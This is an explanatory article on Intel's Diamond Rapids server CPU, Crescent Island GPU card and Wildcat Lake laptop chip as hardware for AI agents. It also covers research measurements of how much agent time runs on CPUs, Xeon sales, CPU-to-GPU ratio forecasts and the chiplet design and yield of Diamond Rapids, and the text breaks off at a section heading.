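# Intel's Diamond Rapids, Crescent Island and Wildcat Lake: hardware for AI agents

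## What Intel showed in August 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Diamond Rapids, Crescent Island and Wildcat Lake are three processors from Intel, an American company that designs chips and runs its own factories. Intel presented them on 24 August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference where engineers explain how their new processors work. It aims all three at AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model produces text, a program carries out the action the text calls for (such as a web search, a database query or running code), and the result goes back to the model, which then produces more text.

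Diamond Rapids is a server CPU that Intel plans to sell as Xeon 7. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. Crescent Island is a GPU on a card that plugs into a server. Intel named it GPU D-series in October. GPUs began as graphics processors. They do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, which is the kind of work required to run a language model. Wildcat Lake, which Intel sells as Core Series 3, is a small processor for cheap laptops and "edge" devices, which are computers placed where data is produced, such as shop tills, robots and smart meters.

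Intel (2026) gave each chip a role. Diamond Rapids is for orchestration, which means starting each step of an agent's work at the right time and moving data between the steps. Crescent Island is for inference, the running of a finished model as opposed to its training. Wildcat Lake is for "client and edge", meaning personal computers and the devices just mentioned. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Kevork Kechichian, who heads Intel's data center business, calling the CPU "the control plane for the modern AI infrastructure", a term from networking for the part of a system that decides where traffic goes. In *Intel maps three layers of agentic AI*, the analyst Peddie takes the division of roles to mean that buyers will match each stage of AI work to suitable hardware and no longer look for one best accelerator.

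These roles come from a sales pitch and are less distinct than they look. A CPU can run a language model, though slowly, and a GPU card needs a CPU in the same server. Other companies were also talking about agents that week. The Hot Chips (2026) programme lists Nvidia's "Driving the Era of Agentic AI", a talk on its Rubin GPU, in the same session as Crescent Island. Google's talk the next day also had "Agentic Era" in its title.

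Only Wildcat Lake was on sale in August. According to Intel's launch notice (2026), laptop makers began selling machines with it on 16 April, and edge systems were to follow in the second quarter. Techzine's *Intel unveils Diamond Rapids* dated the first customer shipments of Crescent Island to the second half of 2026. In mid-October, Intel was still supplying prototypes of the card to some customers, 권 (2026) reported in *인텔, AI 추론용 GPU 'D시리즈' 공개…에이전틱 AI 시장 공략*. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, and Roach (2026) still gave that date in November in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*.

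### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix a bug that makes an online shop charge the wrong tax on refunds. The model runs on a GPU in a data center. A copy of the shop's code is in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can do no damage, which runs on a nearby server CPU.

A hypothetical example with round numbers helps show what limits each step. A model has 70 billion parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training that the model uses for every piece of text. It runs on a GPU that does 10¹⁵ calculations per second and whose memory delivers one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) per second. Neither the model nor the GPU represents an Intel product.

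The CPU prepares the **prompt** before the GPU does any work on the task. It receives the programmer's message over the network and adds the agent's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few source files. It then splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, which are often parts of words. In this example, the prompt comes to 20,000 tokens.

**Reading the prompt, or prefill.** The GPU then processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Each token requires roughly two calculations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. That makes 140 billion calculations per token and 2.8 × 10¹⁵ for the whole prompt, which take 2.8 seconds. The GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory on many tokens at once, so prefill is limited by the speed of calculation rather than the speed of memory.

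**Decode** is the stage in which the model writes its answer. It writes one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. If each weight takes up one byte, the GPU has to read 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. At one terabyte per second, this takes 0.07 seconds, while the calculations take about 0.00014 seconds. The agent gets about 14 tokens per second, and the GPU spends nearly all of that time reading memory while its arithmetic units are idle.

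This is why memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor per second, matters so much for inference. TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats* likewise says that Crescent Island's bandwidth determines how fast the card decodes, and that decoding speed largely determines what a token costs. Operators ease this limit by serving many users together, so that one pass over the weights yields a token for each of them. Many recent models also ease it with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token needs only a fraction of the weights.

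**The tool call.** After 50 tokens, or three and a half seconds, the model has written a short command to run the tests for the refund module. The model can only output text, so it cannot run the command itself. A control program on the CPU, which programmers often call a harness, finds the command in the text, checks whether the agent may use it, and starts it in the sandbox.

**The test run** uses only the CPU, which compiles the code, starts a small test database and runs the tests, perhaps several hundred, across as many cores as are free. This may take seconds for a small project and many minutes for a large one. In a data center, the GPU will normally be serving other agents in the meantime.

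**The next model output.** The tests produce an error log of 2,000 tokens, and the control program appends it to the conversation. A naive system would make the model process all 22,000 tokens again, which would take about 3.1 seconds. Inference software avoids this by keeping a KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), which holds the intermediate results that the model computed for every earlier token. Only the new tokens then need prefill, which takes less than 0.3 seconds. Decode starts again and the model writes a change to the tax code, the CPU saves it to the file, and the tests run again. The loop continues until the tests pass or the agent ends the attempt.

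The KV cache saves time but uses memory. Suppose the invented model has 80 layers and stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token. Then one token takes up 2 × 1,024 × 80 = 163,840 numbers, or about 164 kilobytes at one byte each. After a dozen rounds of edits and test logs, the conversation may have grown to 100,000 tokens and its cache to 16.4 gigabytes. The caches for five such conversations take up more memory than the model's weights. During a long test run, the operator can leave the cache in the GPU's memory, where it takes up space, move it to the CPU's memory, or delete it and run the prefill again later.

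In Intel's plan, Diamond Rapids would assemble the prompts, run the harness and do the testing, while Crescent Island would handle prefill and decode. Wildcat Lake would be in the programmer's laptop, which matters for coding agents because many of them run their tools on the user's own machine and only send text to a model in the data center. How the time divides between CPU and GPU depends heavily on the task and can't be determined from the numbers above without measuring real agents.

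### Number formats

Weights can take up more or less than the one byte assumed earlier. FP4, FP8, FP16 and FP64 are floating-point formats that store a number in 4, 8, 16 and 64 bits, and eight bits make a byte. The 70 billion weights of the invented model fill 560 gigabytes in FP64, 140 in FP16, 70 in FP8 and 35 in FP4. Shorter formats save memory and speed up decode by about the same factor, because the GPU has less to read for each token, but they are less precise. Language models still work with a good deal of rounding, whereas a climate simulation or the pricing of a financial contract may need all 64 bits.

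Crescent Island handles number formats from FP4 to FP64, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU* (2026). Sistla's slides, *Diamond Rapids*, list FP8, FP16 and BF16 among that processor's formats for AI work. BF16 is a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16 but less precision.

### What a processor consists of

A core is the part of a CPU that carries out a program's instructions. A processor with 256 cores can work on 256 programs, or 256 of the refund tests, at the same time. Intel designs P-cores for speed per core and E-cores for small size and low power. Diamond Rapids has only P-cores, and Wildcat Lake has both kinds. GPU makers use the word "core" differently, so the 32 "Xe cores" in Crescent Island can't be meaningfully compared with the 256 cores in Diamond Rapids. Each Xe core contains eight XMX engines, which are circuits that multiply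 whole blocks of numbers at once.

Cores calculate much faster than main memory can deliver data. Designers therefore put small, fast stores called caches on the chip to hold data that a core has used recently. (The KV cache applies the same general idea, but it is data that software manages in ordinary memory.) A core checks its own small caches first and the last-level cache, the largest and slowest, last. If the data isn't there either, the core has to fetch it from main memory, which can mean waiting hundreds of clock cycles.

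A server CPU reaches its main memory through several channels, each moving eight bytes per transfer. Manufacturers state the speed of a channel in millions of transfers per second (MT/s). Diamond Rapids has 16 channels at up to 12,800 MT/s, so its maximum memory bandwidth is 16 × 12,800 million × 8 bytes, or 1.64 terabytes per second. Sistla's slides show the rounded figure, 1.6. The top speed requires MRDIMMs, memory modules that read two groups of memory chips, or ranks, at once. Crescent Island and Wildcat Lake use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops. It is cheaper and slower than HBM, the stacked memory on the large AI GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

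Large processors today are usually made of several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets or tiles, joined in one package. A speck of dust then ruins one small chiplet instead of a whole expensive chip, and the designer can use costly manufacturing only for the parts that benefit from it. The drawback is that moving data between chiplets takes time and power. ServeTheHome's *Intel Core Series 3 (Wildcat Lake) CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Wildcat Lake as having two chiplets. The full version of Diamond Rapids has 22.

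A manufacturing process, or node, is the full set of steps a factory uses to put transistors and wires on silicon. Better processes fit more transistors in the same area and make them faster or reduce their power use. Intel's current process is 18A, and 18A-P is an improved version. The "A" alludes to the ångström, a tenth of a nanometer, but process names stopped matching the size of any part of the transistor long ago.

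### The headline figures

The technical figures in the table come from Intel's August announcement. PCIe is the standard connection between a processor and plug-in cards, and more lanes carry more data per second. CXL uses the same wiring to let a processor share memory with other devices. TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, is the usual measure of an NPU's speed. An NPU is a small circuit in laptop chips that runs AI models on little power.

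| | Diamond Rapids | Crescent Island | Wildcat Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of chip | Server CPU | GPU on a plug-in card | Laptop and edge processor |
| Role in Intel's plan | Orchestration | Inference | Client and edge |
| Computing units | Up to 256 P-cores | 32 Xe cores with 256 XMX engines | 2 P-cores, 4 E-cores, a small GPU, an NPU with up to 17 TOPS |
| Memory | 16 channels at 12,800 MT/s; 1.28 GB of last-level cache | Up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X | Up to LPDDR5X-7467 (7,467 MT/s) |
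| Other figures | 128 lanes of PCIe Gen6 and CXL 3.0 | 350 watts, air-cooled | Wi-Fi 7, Bluetooth 6.0 |
| Process | 18A-P, at least in part | Not stated | 18A |
| Status in August 2026 | Due in 2027 | First shipments planned for late 2026 | On sale |

Crescent Island's process is blank because Intel did not disclose it. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* called it a big question mark, since the process directly affects how many tokens the card can produce per watt.

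"Up to" figures describe the largest configuration, so a buyer may well get less. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) attributes the 256 cores and 1.28 gigabytes of cache to a flagship configuration, and eWeek's *Intel’s 256-Core Diamond Rapids Xeon Targets AMD’s Venice in 2027* (2026) also ties both numbers to the top model. Intel's announcement gives the memory speed without an "up to", but Sistla's slides add one and give 8,000 MT/s as the limit for ordinary DDR5 modules. With those modules, the same multiplication yields about 1.0 terabyte per second, over a third less than the headline figure.

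The gap between the announced figure and Intel's own product is widest for Crescent Island. The announcement gives 480 gigabytes of memory, which is the maximum for cards that partner companies may build. Intel's own card will carry 160, as ServeTheHome reported from the talk. For Wildcat Lake, Intel's April launch notice lists up to 40 "platform TOPS", which TechRadar points out is the combined total for the CPU, GPU and NPU. The August figure of 17 covers only the NPU.

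## How much of an AI agent's work runs on the CPU

Intel's plan for Diamond Rapids assumes that agents need more general-purpose computing than chatbots do. In *英特尔下代服务器芯片Diamond Rapids亮相，押注AI Agent时代*, 张 calls this the core of the company's bet that agents would make the CPU important again in data centers where most spending now goes to GPUs. A chatbot needs a CPU mainly to pass text in and out, but an agent like the one fixing the refund bug also needs one to run its tools.

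Several research groups measured this extra work in 2025 and 2026 and found that tools took 2 to 89 percent of an agent's running time, depending on the study and the task. Most of that variation can be explained, and the causes matter more to a processor buyer than an average would.

### The measurements

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and an H200, a faster GPU with HBM. The language models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran on the machine's own GPU. The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, and later studies often cite it under that title. Three of its five authors work at the Georgia Institute of Technology and two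 at Intel.

The CPU took the largest share of the time in question answering with retrieval, where a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Searching 115 gigabytes of web text took 81 to 83 percent of the total time on the Intel machine and up to 89 percent on the Nvidia one. A chemistry agent spent 85 to 88 percent of its time calculating the shapes of large molecules, but with medium-sized molecules the language model took more than half. The language model took the largest share in an agent that solved math problems with an online calculator, at 88 percent of the time on the Intel machine and 77 percent on the Nvidia one.

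Raj and colleagues also measured energy, on the Nvidia machine only. They counted "dynamic" energy, which is what a chip uses beyond its idle draw. The CPU's share was 61 percent in retrieval and 11–18 percent in the math agent. In coding, it rose from 10–16 percent with a few tasks at a time to 33 percent with 128.

Two choices in this study raise the CPU's share. The retrieval agent used exact search, which compares a question with every entry in the collection, whereas many commercial systems use an approximate index that checks only a small fraction of them. The study also used small models, which answer faster than large ones, so tools take up more of the total time. Neither choice is unusual in research, but Intel benefits from a high number, and the 89 percent should not be taken as typical.

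*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), from Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia, has no CPU seller among its authors. The researchers rented a virtual machine with 24 virtual CPUs on an AMD server chip and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet, which is closer to how most companies use agents. They recorded the model's outputs once and replayed them in later runs so that random differences between answers would not distort the timings. Local tools took 62 percent of the time in retrieval, 39 percent in coding and 10.5 percent in web search.

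Chang, Zhou and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance ran the broadest survey, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). They tested ten applications, including coding assistants, a research agent and agents that operate a browser or a desktop. In five of the ten, tools and their environment took about as much time as the model or more. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports a much smaller share for tools, with the model taking 71 to 98 percent of the running time in every test. The tools' share was largest in two sets of tasks, one built around looking things up and the other around working in a command line.

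Results differ even between studies of the same activity, as the table shows for coding agents. The last row comes from a paper that Intel cites on its company blog. The row above it comes from *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measured 144 coding tasks and counted the start-up of the agent and its sandbox separately.

| Source | Model and hardware | Tools' share of time in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Small model on an RTX Pro 6000, with Intel Xeon | 25–38% |
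| Raj and colleagues | Small model on an H200, with Nvidia Grace | Up to 65% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash over the internet, with AMD EPYC | 39% |
| *AgentCgroup* | The models Haiku and GLM | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |
| Paper cited by Intel | Not given in Intel's post | About 60% |

Sandbox start-up also runs on the CPU, so counting it could put the CPU's share in the *AgentCgroup* result at more than half. But an operator can avoid much of that work by preparing sandboxes in advance, and start-up happens only once even in a long session.

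### Why the share varies so much

The CPU's share of the work depends partly on what the tool does. Retrieval computes continuously, while a web search mostly waits for other computers. Choi and colleagues found that web search spent 49 percent of its time on outside search services and websites, and 10.5 percent on summarizing the results locally. Coding falls between the two and varies widely. Listing the files in a folder takes almost no computation, while a large test suite can keep many cores busy for minutes. In *AgentCgroup*, tools took from 0 to 86 percent of the active time, depending on the task. When a model reasons through a math problem without tools, there is no tool time, and the CPU only has to handle the text and keep the GPU supplied with work.

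Choi and colleagues then sent in one request every two seconds and raised the number of cores available to the tools from two to eight. Retrieval became 13 times faster, coding 1.88 times and web search 1.04 times. Retrieval sped up more than fourfold because the searches had also slowed each other down on two cores. Limiting the number of simultaneous searches to the number of cores made retrieval 3.2 times faster on average without any new hardware. The same limit made coding 2.8 times slower because commands had to wait.

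The model's speed also affects how much the CPU matters. Raj and colleagues attribute the high coding figure on the Nvidia machine to its faster GPU, which shortened the time spent on the model but not the time spent on tools. When Choi and colleagues tripled the model's response time, going from two to eight cores made coding only 1.09 times faster, because the agents' test runs were spread out and seldom competed for the same cores.

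A tool can also take a long time without giving the CPU much work. A program that waits three seconds for a website, for example, hardly uses a core. *AgentLens* (2026) therefore divides the CPU time used during tool calls by the time that passed. The result was 1.33 for SWE-agent, a coding agent, which means that its tools kept an average of 1.33 cores busy while they ran. For LangGraph, a general framework for building agents, it was 1.01. Both frameworks called tools infrequently, but those calls used the CPU heavily.

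The CPU load is much lower when averaged over a whole request, including the time spent waiting for the model. Choi and colleagues measured an average of 86 percent of one core for retrieval, 22 percent for coding and 14 percent for web search. A thousand coding agents working at the same time would therefore keep about 220 cores busy on average, fewer than the 256 in the largest Diamond Rapids. An operator would need spare cores, because test runs come in bursts.

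Intel describes the CPU's role as orchestration, which fits these results poorly. Choi and colleagues left the orchestrator out of their detailed analysis because it rarely causes a noticeable bottleneck. If agents need many cores, it is because of the tools they run, mostly software that existed long before language models, such as search indexes, compilers and tests.

### Two sums

Suppose one step of an agent's loop takes 9 seconds, with 6 seconds of model time and 3 seconds of tool time. A CPU that runs the tools twice as fast cuts tool time to 1.5 seconds and the whole step to 7.5 seconds, which makes the agent 9 / 7.5 = 1.2 times faster. Even if the tools took no time, the agent would be only 9 / 6 = 1.5 times faster, the same gain as doubling the speed of the model. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes.

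*TraceLab* (2026), which analyzes real use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, puts the average request at about 8 steps and 11 tool calls. At 9 seconds per step, such a request takes 72 seconds, and the faster CPU reduces that to 60. A programmer would notice the difference, but a chip with twice the speed makes the request only 1.2 times faster. Based on the shares of time that Choi and colleagues measured for tools, doubling the speed of all local tools would make retrieval 1.45 times faster, coding 1.24 times and web search 1.06 times.

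The number of cores an operator needs depends on how many steps the cluster completes per second and how much CPU time each step takes. Suppose a cluster completes 50 steps per second and each step takes 3 core-seconds (a core-second is one core working for one second). Then 50 × 3 = 150 cores are busy on average, less than 60 percent of one 256-core Diamond Rapids.

The 3 seconds in the first sum are elapsed time, whereas the 3 core-seconds in the second are processor work. They are equal only if each tool keeps exactly one core busy. At the intensity that *AgentLens* measured for SWE-agent, 3 seconds of tool time amount to 4 core-seconds, and the cluster needs 200 cores. If the tools are web lookups that compute for a tenth of the time and wait for the rest, it needs 15 cores. Tools would take a third of the running time in both cases. Shares of running time, which make up most of the published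 evidence, are therefore a weak guide to how many processors to buy.

### What could change the balance

Some of the CPU's work could move to GPUs. For the web agent in their study, Raj and colleagues chose LexRank, a summarizer that uses ordinary statistics on the CPU to pick out important sentences. LexRank took about half of the running time on the Intel machine. They could have used a language model instead, which would have moved that work to the GPU. Search indexes can also run on GPUs if they fit in the GPU's memory. Some "tool time" is already model time. In *AgentCgroup*, 17 percent of Haiku's tool time went to a tool that hands part of the job to another agent.

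Better software can also remove work. Chang and colleagues looked at 373,678 searches from a commercial search agent and found that repeated queries made up two thirds of all calls. Storing the answers would make many of those calls unnecessary. Raj and colleagues processed 1.7 times as many requests per second on their Nvidia machine under heavy load by limiting how many could be in progress at once. Without the limit, too many tool jobs competed for the cores and the GPU had too little to do. An operator with this problem would do well to try the limit before buying more cores.

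Faster models and GPUs increase the share of each step's time spent on tools. If the model's part of a 9-second step falls from 6 seconds to 3, the tools' share rises from a third to a half. The GPUs also finish more steps per second, which creates more tool work for the CPUs. This is probably the best technical argument for Intel's position, since GPUs have been improving faster than CPUs. But it assumes that developers use the added speed to finish sooner, and they may instead use it for larger models or longer reasoning. If model time rose to 15 seconds per step, the tools' share would drop to a sixth.

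### Xeon sales and shortages in 2026

Intel's sales fit the idea that agents raise demand for CPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, which ended on 26 September, revenue from its Data Center and AI segment rose 78 percent from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). It was the segment's fastest growth in 15 years, while Intel's PC business shrank by 5 percent. The segment brought in $5.1 billion in the first quarter, according to HotHardware's *Intel Crushes Earnings as Stock Soars*.

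Intel could apparently have sold more CPUs. In July, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts that demand was still outpacing supply (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). In October, he said he was "disappointed" that the company had not met demand in the third quarter. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) lists the three causes he gave. The Intel 3 manufacturing process was producing too few good chips, and production took too long. The whole industry was short of the organic substrates on which Intel mounts its latest Xeons. An explosion in October, which killed two workers, had also shut down a factory in Israel that makes older server CPUs.

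All three are production problems. A shortage can arise even with ordinary demand if a factory falls behind. Intel was already short of CPUs a year earlier, when its finance chief, David Zinsner, said the main cause was limited capacity on two older manufacturing processes, according to CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage*. An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he had not seen such shortages. He suspected that server makers like Dell had secured enough supply for business customers, while the largest cloud companies were taking everything they could get.

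The 78 percent growth is measured against a weak quarter. The segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $4.1 billion, no higher than the year before, Tom's Hardware reported. Martin (2026) noted in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* that Intel's business in custom chips, which it designs for individual customers, more than doubled, so the rest of the segment, including Xeon, must have grown by less than 78 percent. Revenue also rises when customers choose more expensive models or when Intel shifts factory capacity from PC chips to server chips, and Tom's Hardware named both as factors in 2025.

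Companies also replace their servers every few years whether or not they use agents, and a new Xeon adds the same amount to Intel's revenue in either case. Anthony (2026), in *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first*, writes that limits on data center power also affect when companies replace servers. A company that has no more electricity to draw on can replace several old machines with one efficient new one and use the power it saves for GPUs. Such a purchase is related to AI, but it isn't evidence that agents need more cores.

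None of these figures separates the processors that run agents' tools from the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth comes from agents. Agents seem likely to account for a real part of it, because growth this fast is hard to explain by replacement alone, and Intel, its customers and its competitors all mention agents.

### One CPU for every GPU

Forecasters often express the expected demand as a ratio of CPUs to GPUs. The most detailed forecast comes from an August report by Bank of America, which 许 covers in *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？*. The bank's analysts estimate one CPU for every four GPUs in systems that train models and one for every two in systems that run them. With agents, they expect the ratio to approach one to one. They raised their forecast for the server CPU market in 2030 from about $170 billion to more than $210 billion, including some $90 billion for separate CPU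 servers for agents.

Bank of America advises its clients to buy shares in AMD and Nvidia, both of which sell server CPUs, and a larger CPU market supports that advice. The bank forecasts, however, that Intel's share of the market's value will fall from about 34 percent in 2026 to 22 percent in 2030. Other prominent predictions come from companies that sell CPUs. *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, said agents rely more on CPUs. In *Arm CEO* (Liang, 2026), the head of Arm, which sells CPUs and licenses CPU designs, predicts the same. Both executives may well be right, and they know their customers' plans better than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial interest in saying so.

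Martin's anonymous executive also has a reason to welcome the forecast, because his company sells servers. But he said that so far his business customers were not building data centers for one-to-one ratios. He does expect them to need many more CPUs as they run more AI on their own premises.

The ratio of CPUs to GPUs is a crude measure, because a CPU can have 16 cores or 256. The Nvidia machine that Raj and colleagues used already had one CPU per GPU, and that CPU had 72 cores. The sums above give a rough idea of what a one-to-one ratio would mean with a chip like Diamond Rapids. At 50 steps per second and 6 seconds of model time per step, the GPUs are serving 300 agents at any moment. If one GPU can serve 30 agents at once, the cluster has 10 GPUs and 150 busy cores, or 15 cores per GPU. A 256-core processor would therefore be enough for 17 GPUs. One GPU would have to serve 512 agents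 at once to keep all 256 cores busy.

These inputs are invented, and heavier tools or faster models would bring the numbers closer together. Operators also want spare cores and need CPUs for storage, networking and databases. Still, the example suggests that a ratio near one to one would require either much smaller CPUs than the largest Diamond Rapids or much more tool work per step than in most of the measurements.

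### Intel's proposal to count agents per rack

Intel has proposed a measure of its own. Eibschitz Segal, in *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, an opinion piece on Intel's website, argues that buyers should ask how many agents a rack can serve within a set response time. A rack is the tall cabinet that holds a data center's servers, and operators usually plan power and cooling per rack. The essay defines the measure as a product:

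Delivered agents per rack = theoretical agents per rack × routing efficiency × resource balance × offload efficiency

The theoretical number of agents depends on the rack's processors, memory and bandwidth. Routing efficiency measures how well the software assigns work to machines. Resource balance accounts for losses from bottlenecks and queues. Offload efficiency accounts for capacity regained by moving routine jobs, such as compression, from the cores to specialized circuits. If a rack could serve 1,000 agents in theory and the three factors were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, multiplying them would give 684 agents in practice. These values are hypothetical, as Eibschitz Segal's essay gives no measured ones.

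The response time would be a "p99" target, meaning that 99 percent of the work has to finish within it. This is sensible because, as an operator adds agents to a rack, total work can keep rising while the users with the slowest responses wait even longer, and an average would hide those delays. Agents count toward the measure only up to the point where the slowest one percent of the work exceeds the target.

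Eibschitz Segal supports the case with an analysis of 739 recorded conversations with Claude Code. The share of time spent on the CPU side or waiting for it rose from less than 1 percent with a single request to as much as 15 percent with 32 at once. Most of the increase came from queueing and scheduling. This supports her point that a test with one agent is of little use for judging a busy system. It is weaker evidence for a CPU shortage, because at least 85 percent of the time was spent elsewhere even under load, and better scheduling might shorten the queues without adding cores.

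She also cites an estimate that GPUs serving agents that execute code do useful work only 50 to 60 percent of the time, because the GPU waits whenever an agent waits for its sandbox. This holds for a GPU that serves one agent or a few in step, but not for one that many users share. But sharing requires storing the KV caches of waiting agents, possibly for a long time, since Chang and colleagues found that agents in commercial use often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps.

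The largest weakness of agents per rack as a measure is that agents differ in how much work they do. A rack that serves a thousand web search agents may serve far fewer agents that run test suites. The result also depends on the model, the response time chosen and whether the GPUs are in the same rack, so two vendors could publish accurate figures that can't be compared. Eibschitz Segal partly concedes this and asks that every performance claim, including Intel's, state the number of simultaneous agents and the latency target. Intel intends to publish results based on records of real agent use, though it would help if someone other than a chip maker chose the records.

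Intel's competitors promote measures that suit their own chips. NVIDIA wants buyers to count completed user sessions and stresses the speed of each core. AMD published a per-rack comparison, and Futurum's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* argues that AMD chose the tasks to reward high core counts. Arm developed a test of seven agent workloads with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, and Uko (2026) reported in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* that Arm's processor beat an AMD chip on it. Intel's formula gives credit for special circuits that take work off the cores, which its Xeons have. In October Intel wrote in a press release that the industry increasingly measures performance by the number of agents a rack can sustain, and linked those words to Eibschitz Segal's essay.

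## Diamond Rapids: 22 pieces of silicon in one package

Intel spreads the 256 cores of the largest Diamond Rapids over 16 small chiplets. Six larger pieces hold the shared cache, the memory controllers and the outside connections.

### From one chiplet to the whole processor

A core chiplet holds up to 16 P-cores of a new design called Panther Cove. The cores sit in a four-by-four grid, according to Rißka's *Intel Diamond Rapids*, and are the only part of the processor that Intel makes on its newest process, 18A-P.

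Four core chiplets lie side by side on top of a base tile, which contains the last-level cache that their cores share. Intel calls this stack of 4 × 16 = 64 cores a compute building block. Intel makes the base tile on Intel 3-T, a version of the older Intel 3 process. Rißka explains that the "T" refers to through-silicon vias, copper connections that run vertically through a chip. The base tile needs them because all power and data for the core chiplets have to come up through it.

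The full processor has four of these blocks and two fabric hubs, which handle memory and everything outside the package. The hubs lie in the middle, with the blocks around them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores* gives the process for each kind of piece:

| Piece | Number | Process | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core chiplet | 16 | Intel 18A-P | Up to 16 cores each |
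| Base tile | 4 | Intel 3-T | 320 megabytes of last-level cache each |
| Fabric hub | 2 | Intel 3 | Memory controllers, connections, accelerators |

That makes 16 × 16 = 256 cores and 16 + 4 + 2 = 22 pieces. *Intel Diamond Rapids Packs 256 Cores, 16 Core Chiplets* (Leong, 2026) gives the same count. Sistla's slides describe both the number of chiplets per base tile and the number of blocks per processor as scalable. Intel could therefore build a 128-core model from two full blocks, or from four blocks with two core chiplets each, without designing new silicon.

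### Why chip makers divide a processor

A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a round disc of silicon, and every wafer has some defects. Suppose they land at random, with an average of D defects per square centimetre. A chip with an area of A square centimetres then has A × D defects on average. To find the chance that it has none, imagine the chip as a grid of tiny squares, each with a very small chance of a defect. The chip is flawless only if every square is, and multiplying all those chances together gives

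yield = e^(−A × D)

where e is about 2.718. Yield is the share of chips that work. The table applies the formula to a small chiplet and to a single large chip with the area of 16 such chiplets. The areas and defect densities are illustrative, as Sistla's slides give no dimensions for the real pieces.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 0.5 cm² piece | Yield of an 8 cm² piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 82% | 4% |
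| 0.2 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 45% |

This gain comes from testing the pieces before assembly, so that a defect wastes only one small chiplet. If Intel picked 16 untested pieces at random, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.82 to the 16th power, which is again 4 percent.

Using small pieces greatly increases output. A standard wafer of about 707 square centimetres has room for 88 of the large chips, ignoring waste at the edges. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, three or four of them would work. The same wafer has room for 1,414 small pieces, of which about 1,158 would work, enough for 72 processors.

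Real factories do better with large chips than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a cheaper model. Defect density also falls as a process matures, and the table shows that dividing a chip then matters less. Current lithography machines can't expose a chip much larger than 8 cm² in one piece, so a larger design has to be divided whatever the defect density.

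Assembly also causes losses, so a design with this many pieces needs a very reliable assembly line. If each of the 22 pieces had a 99 percent chance of being attached successfully, only 80 percent of packages would work (0.99²² ≈ 0.80), and each failure could ruin 21 good pieces. With a 99.9 percent chance, 98 percent would work.

Using 18A-P only for the cores makes sense because cache cells and the circuits that drive external wires gain little from it. Both have shrunk much less than other circuits in recent processes.

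### Two kinds of joint

Intel attaches the core chiplets to the base tiles with Foveros Direct, its name for hybrid bonding. Both surfaces have small copper pads set into glass-like insulation. The factory polishes the surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses them together so that the insulation sticks. Heating then makes the copper pads expand, and each facing pair fuses into one piece of metal without solder.

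The pads can sit very close together because there is no solder to spread sideways and touch neighbouring pads. At a spacing of 10 micrometres, one square millimetre holds 10,000 connections. Ordinary solder bumps between a chip and its package are roughly 100 micrometres apart, which allows about 100 connections in the same area. The connections are also very short, so sending a signal from a core to the cache beneath it takes little energy. Intel already used Foveros Direct in Clearwater Forest, an E-core server processor launched as Xeon 6+ in the second quarter of 2026.

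The base tiles and fabric hubs lie beside each other, and Intel connects them with copper wires in the package substrate, the board of resin and copper that carries the chips. The links follow UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an industry standard for connections between chiplets, which Intel had already used in Wildcat Lake. The standard's "S" variant is for standard substrates. Sistla's slides give the speed as "16G", meaning that each wire carries 16 billion bits per second.

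The processor needs many such wires. At full speed, its memory delivers 1.64 terabytes per second. If the four base tiles share that equally, each receives 410 gigabytes, or 3,280 gigabits, per second. At 16 gigabits per second per wire, each tile needs 205 wires for incoming data, plus more for outgoing data and any overhead for addresses and error checks.

### Leaving out the silicon bridges

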